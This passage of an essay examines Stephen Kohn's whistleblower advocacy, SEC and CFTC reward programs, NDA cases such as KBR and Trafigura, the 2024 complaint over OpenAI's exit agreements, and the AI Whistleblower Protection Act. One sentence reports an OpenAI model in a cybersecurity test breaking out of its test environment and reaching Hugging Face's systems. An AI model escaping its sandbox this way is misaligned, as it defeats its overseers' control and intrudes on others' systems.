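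Kohn's evidence is stronger for rewards in general than for very large ones. By 2020 the SEC program had produced more than $2.5 billion in sanctions, of which $750 million had gone back to investors, and had paid whistleblowers over $500 million. He also cites a 2019 study by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis of four major health care cases under the False Claims Act. The cases recovered $1.9 billion, and Leder-Luis estimated that they saved the government another $18.9 billion over five years by changing how health care providers behaved. But the study covers only those four cases, and it measures the effect of enforcement that whistleblowers started, not whether a 30 percent award deters more fraud than a 10 percent award.

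The Birkenfeld case has a similar weakness as evidence. In his 2020 essay, Kohn credits the "deterrent effect" of the $104 million award with unprecedented reforms in offshore banking, and lists the UBS settlement and the disclosure of clients' names among the results. UBS settled in February 2009, more than three years before the IRS paid Birkenfeld, so the size of his award could not have caused these changes, though his information may well have. The better evidence is from September 2012, when newspapers in Switzerland predicted that other bankers would follow his example.

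### Opportunists and wrongdoers

Rewards may also attract people with false or worthless claims. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) builds this risk into an economic model. Reporting harms the employee, as in Kohn's account, but the employee can also invent a violation and has some chance of succeeding. A larger reward therefore encourages both true and false reports. Kohn answers that the government pays only after a successful enforcement action, so a false report normally earns nothing.

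The rule protects the award fund better than it protects the agency's time. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. So many tips are a nuisance, but two extreme cases are weak evidence of how most people respond to a reward.

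The Chamber also warned that whistleblowers would let a fraud grow in order to collect more. In 2011 Kohn dismissed this as a sign of hostility toward whistleblowers and wrote that the center knew of no published court decision that supported it. But in fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long. The agency did not report why they waited, and fear of losing a job is as plausible a reason as greed. Still, the reductions make waiting for a larger penalty less profitable.

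Another objection is that when a whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, as Birkenfeld did, the public may end up paying that person twice for the same fraud. Kohn replies that participants often have the best information. He quotes the SEC, which wrote in explaining its 2011 rules that sophisticated frauds are hard to prosecute without help from "participants in the scheme or their coconspirators". Dodd-Frank bars awards to people convicted of a related crime, and the SEC can pay other participants less. It reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

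### The reward programs in 2025 and 2026

SEC whistleblower awards fell by 90 percent between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, then partly recovered in fiscal 2026. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and those for 2026 come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
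|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The 2023 total was unusual because a single award of $279 million made up almost half of it. Still, the SEC had enough money in fiscal 2025. Its award fund held $318.5 million at the end of that year, about five times what the agency had awarded during it. The SEC also denied claims from 275 people that year. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

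In response, the center defended the incentive. Kohn warned in Sadoudi (2026), *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, that financial crimes would "continue to go unreported" unless whistleblowers had a reason to come forward. In August 2026 he told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" were "self-defeating". By then the SEC had awarded about $88 million for the year, nearly 90 percent of it to three people. It awarded roughly $70 million more in the last seven weeks of the year, across about 40 awards, which lowered the year's average award from more than $3 million to $2.4 million.

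Other whistleblower lawyers were less alarmed. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw reason for "cautious optimism" in the 2025 figures, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). He pointed to 82 preliminary recommendations for further awards. Smoak, writing for another whistleblower law firm, finds that the SEC has become stingier but is still committed to the program.

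Future awards depend on what the SEC collects, which is shrinking. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the agency's fiscal 2026 results at 348 enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the 30 percent maximum would come to $330 million, little more than half the 2023 total.

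The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, runs its own Dodd-Frank reward program. Fuson (2026) reported in September that the agency had granted 15 whistleblower awards totaling more than $158 million (*CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). In November, the agency gave 14 people more than $11 million, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

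### The firm's financial stake

Kohn's firm earns fees under the laws that the center campaigns for. The firm claims more than $125 million in awards for its SEC clients alone. It has not published its fees, but the common rate of one third would come to about $42 million on awards of that size. Both the firm and its clients would earn more from larger awards and fewer exclusions, which the center has sought since 2010.

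Kohn has sometimes disclosed this. A note at the end of his 2020 essay against caps identifies him as a partner in the firm and says he "currently represents SEC whistleblowers who could be impacted by the proposed rule changes". The center's 2010 report to the SEC described its executive director's long experience with whistleblowers without mentioning his law firm. In 2026, Wang and Sadoudi both quoted Kohn only as the center's chairman. Sadoudi's author's note discloses that she was an intern at his firm.

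Kohn argues more broadly that the firm's interest and the public's coincide. He says that wrongdoers fund the awards "at no expense to the taxpayers" and that the government keeps at least 70 percent of what it collects. He also serves the center without pay. None of this removes the conflict of interest, but much of his evidence comes from economists and the SEC, whose figures readers can check without relying on him.

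## Secrecy agreements, the OpenAI complaint and the AI whistleblower bill

Kohn's work on AI grew out of his long campaign against secrecy agreements. Many employers have workers sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which requires them to keep information secret, or a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticize the company. His firm has fought such terms since the Macktal case, in which a settlement restricted what a nuclear plant electrician could tell regulators.

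In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told nuclear companies to search their agreements for such restrictions and tell workers they could ignore them. It banned the restrictions by regulation in 1993. In *CFTC Begins Its Enforcement of NDA Rule with Action Against Trafigura*, Calitri traces today's financial rules on NDAs directly to that regulation. Calitri is an associate at Kohn's firm, so this is the firm's version of the history, but the nuclear rule came first and had the same purpose.

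### Rule 21F-17 and the KBR case

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, its rule on NDAs, in the rulemaking that followed the Dodd-Frank Act. It provides that "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing an NDA, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The SEC does not have to show that the contract silenced anyone.

The agency first applied the rule to a contract's wording in a case against KBR, a Houston engineering company. KBR had witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be fired for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. Some of these investigations concerned possible securities violations, so a witness who wanted to report KBR to the SEC would have needed permission from KBR's lawyers.

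In April 2015 KBR agreed to pay $130,000 without admitting or denying the charge. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) acknowledges that KBR had not apparently stopped any employee from talking to the agency, but the potential to discourage reports was enough for the charge. KBR added a line telling employees that they could go to federal agencies without its approval, and agreed to try to contact those in the United States who had signed the old statement since August 2011.

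Independent reporting corroborates Kohn's part in the case. He represented Harry Barko, a former KBR employee who had been suing the company since 2005 over military contracts in Iraq. In *KBR to pay SEC penalty in whistleblower protection case*, Raymond (2015) reported for Reuters that the investigation appeared to have stemmed from Barko's complaint. Kohn gave Reuters a copy of what he had sent the SEC and the Justice Department in 2014. His firm now takes credit for "filing the first successful SEC case" against restrictive NDAs. That wording is loose, because Kohn filed a complaint and the SEC brought the case.

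The penalty was trivial for a company of KBR's size, and far below the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. But the case showed that the SEC would act on the text of an agreement alone. According to Calitri, the SEC had brought eleven cases over severance or separation agreements by mid-2024. The largest penalty Sayidali and colleagues mention under the rule was $18 million, in fiscal 2024.

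### The Trafigura case

The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, has a nearly identical rule, which it first enforced on June 17, 2024. Trafigura, a commodities trader, agreed to pay $55 million to settle charges that it traded gasoline on inside information, manipulated a fuel oil benchmark, and violated the whistleblower rule through its contracts. The total does not show how much of the payment was for the contracts.

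Between 2017 and 2020, Trafigura's agreements barred employees from sharing confidential information with third parties unless a law or court order required it, so an employee could answer a subpoena but not volunteer information to a regulator. KBR had explicitly threatened to punish people who spoke without permission, whereas Trafigura had used a broad confidentiality clause with no exception for regulators. The CFTC's case therefore extended the principle to much more ordinary contracts.

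Two of the agency's commissioners objected. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* called this a new interpretation that let the agency "line-item edit" NDAs seven years after adopting the rule. *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham* said the order left out important details about which contract language broke the rule. Their complaint about a lack of fair warning has some force, because the agency had never enforced the rule before.

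The firm also claims Trafigura as its case, but the evidence is weaker than for KBR. *Trafigura Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to $55 Million Enforcement Action by CFTC* (Schweller, 2024) credits a whistleblower, but it appeared in Whistleblower Network News, which the partners' foundation helps to fund.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint

The dispute at OpenAI became public in May 2024, when Vox reported that the company could take back *vested equity* (shares or similar pay already earned) from departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he "did not know this was happening", according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). OpenAI says it voided the non-disparagement terms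 for all current and former employees that month.

On June 4, Kokotajlo and 12 other AI company insiders published their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kohn's firm filed its complaint with the SEC the same month, on behalf of what he describes as "one or more employees or former employees". On July 1 he sent the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, a seven-page letter asking for an immediate investigation. A copy went to Congress. The Washington Post (2024) obtained it from Senator Grassley's office and published the story on July 13. Grassley, who had also pressed the IRS over the delays to Birkenfeld's award, said OpenAI's agreements "must change". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, separately represented current and former OpenAI employees who had raised concerns about the company.

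The letter challenged four terms in OpenAI's agreements and matched each with earlier SEC cases.

| Term challenged | Effect on an employee | An earlier SEC case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clause with no exception for the SEC | A report to the SEC could count as forbidden criticism | Brink's, 2022 |
| Company consent needed to give federal authorities confidential information | The company learns of the report and can refuse | KBR, 2015 |
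| Duty to keep the agreement itself secret | The employee cannot show anyone the unlawful terms | J.P. Morgan, 2024 |
| Waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee takes the risk of reporting for no payment | BlueLinx, 2016 |

Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a nondisclosure clause. He also wanted the company to tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report anonymously. He wrote that the SEC should fine OpenAI for "each improper agreement" and order it to remedy the chilling effect of its past practices. At a company with hundreds of employees, these fines could easily total more than $1 million, which would make his clients eligible for an award. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists payment for people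 who report illegal NDAs among the firm's requests.

The firm kept the complaint and its attached contracts confidential, so most outsiders have only Kohn's description of the terms. OpenAI did not dispute that description in its reply to the Post. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, said the company's whistleblower policy protected "employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She directly answered the first of the four objections, but not those about consent, secrecy or waived awards.

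In a letter to Altman on August 1, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. In November a second spokesperson said that OpenAI had updated its documents and that its policy covered reports to any government agency, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024).

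### Does the rule cover a private company?

The SEC's rule applies to any "person", so it covered OpenAI in 2024 even though the company's shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Private companies also sell shares to investors and can defraud them.

The best precedent is the SEC's September 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company in Nebraska. Monolith's separation agreements let former employees file claims with federal agencies but made them give up any award, much like the fourth term in Kohn's letter. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, 22 people had signed the agreements, and the company paid $225,000, or about $10,000 per agreement. The firm calls it the first such case against a private company that was not a broker or investment adviser. Monolith settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's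 reading of the rule, but that reading fits the rule's wording.

The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An NDA that allowed such reports but barred an engineer from telling a member of Congress about a dangerous model would comply with it.

It is not publicly known what the SEC did with Kohn's complaint. He told the Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded, and the SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a submission exists. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, would have good reason to announce one, but *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, which the firm published after July 2025, describes the complaint without reporting a result. The SEC may still be investigating, or may have closed the matter without announcing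 it.

### Kohn's view of AI risk

Kohn wants AI workers to be free to report dangers. "This is not about halting or destroying the development of AI," he wrote when the letter became public. He added that "you cannot build safe AGI in the dark", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Kohn bases his argument for urgency on statements by AI companies and the government. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* quotes OpenAI's description of some risks as "existential" and Google DeepMind's warning that future systems might deceive people or help develop weapons. Quoting the companies makes his argument awkward for them to dismiss, but adds no evidence about how likely such disasters are. He himself argues that without information from insiders, the government will be poorly equipped to police AI. By May 2025 he was also criticizing the companies'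 conduct, calling it "unacceptable" to rush unsafe technology to market for profit at the expense of national security.

In 2024 Kohn advised AI workers that the safest way to report a safety concern was an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the CFTC. Both agencies regulate financial markets, so his advice works best for an employee who can connect the danger to fraud. Frances Haugen did this when she accused Facebook of misleading investors about its products' harms. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that potential whistleblowers would not want to "take a guess" at whether their concern was enough of a financial issue for the SEC.

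Kohn acknowledged the problem to Bloomberg Tax, saying that the "vast majority of issues" raised by a developing technology would fall outside existing law and that courts would be reluctant to act where Congress had not. Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them from being fired.

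### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with six sponsors including himself, three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology. It would also protect those who report an "AI violation", which the bill defines to include any breach of federal law connected with AI and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This last provision would fill the gap in protection for people who report dangers that are still legal.

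Workers would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting such a problem. They could go to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. If the employer punished them, they would complain to the Labor Department, and after 180 days they could take the case to a jury in federal court. A worker who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

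Kohn called the bill "a home run for whistleblowers" in a statement by the National Whistleblower Center (2025). The center and 21 other groups urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

The praise is striking because the bill offers no rewards, and Kohn has long argued that insiders need them. The firm explains that Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. This is reasonable, since a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty that a whistleblower could share. But on Kohn's own theory, the bill would make speaking up less risky without giving anyone a financial reason to do it.

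### Proposed amendments and company objections

The most detailed criticism comes from the bill's supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a worker to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. An employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the worker had no protection. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees already does.

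Gitau and colleagues also want a ban modeled on Rule 21F-17, which makes the agreement itself a violation. The bill would make an NDA unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report, but it would not penalize the company for imposing it. The center claims in its statement that the bill would "prevent" employers from using contracts to get around whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues are more convincing, because a worker who does not know that an NDA is void may never report anything. The omission matters especially for Kohn, whose cases against KBR and OpenAI depended on Rule 21F-17.

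Another weakness of the bill is that it doesn't explicitly include equity in back pay. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues. If such an engineer lost a year's pay, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Gitau and colleagues think courts could read the bill as covering equity, but the case law is unsettled, so they want Congress to say so explicitly.

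Their other proposals include fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also cover outside researchers who test models under a written agreement, and protect workers whose visas depend on their employer. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests protecting reports that a company has broken its own safety rules.

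AI companies appear to have said little publicly against the bill. When Bloomberg Tax asked about whistleblower protection in 2024, before the bill existed, Microsoft declined to comment and Meta and Google did not reply. OpenAI said its policy allows employees to raise concerns, but its confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal trade secrets. That distinction could be hard to apply, since a specific warning about a model may have to include technical details. Federal trade secret law already exempts confidential reports to the government about suspected violations of law, but an employee reporting a danger that breaks no law could not count on it.

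### California's law and the bill's prospects

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some AI workers since January 2026, but its threshold is much higher than the federal bill's. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers a safety warning only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning that a medical chatbot could kill 20 patients would not qualify, though it could under the federal bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible. The federal bill, however, would not protect a worker who reported a violation of a state law such as SB 53.

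Congress had not passed the federal bill by the fall of 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment looked like the protections' best chance of a vote, but in July Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. If the whistleblower bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
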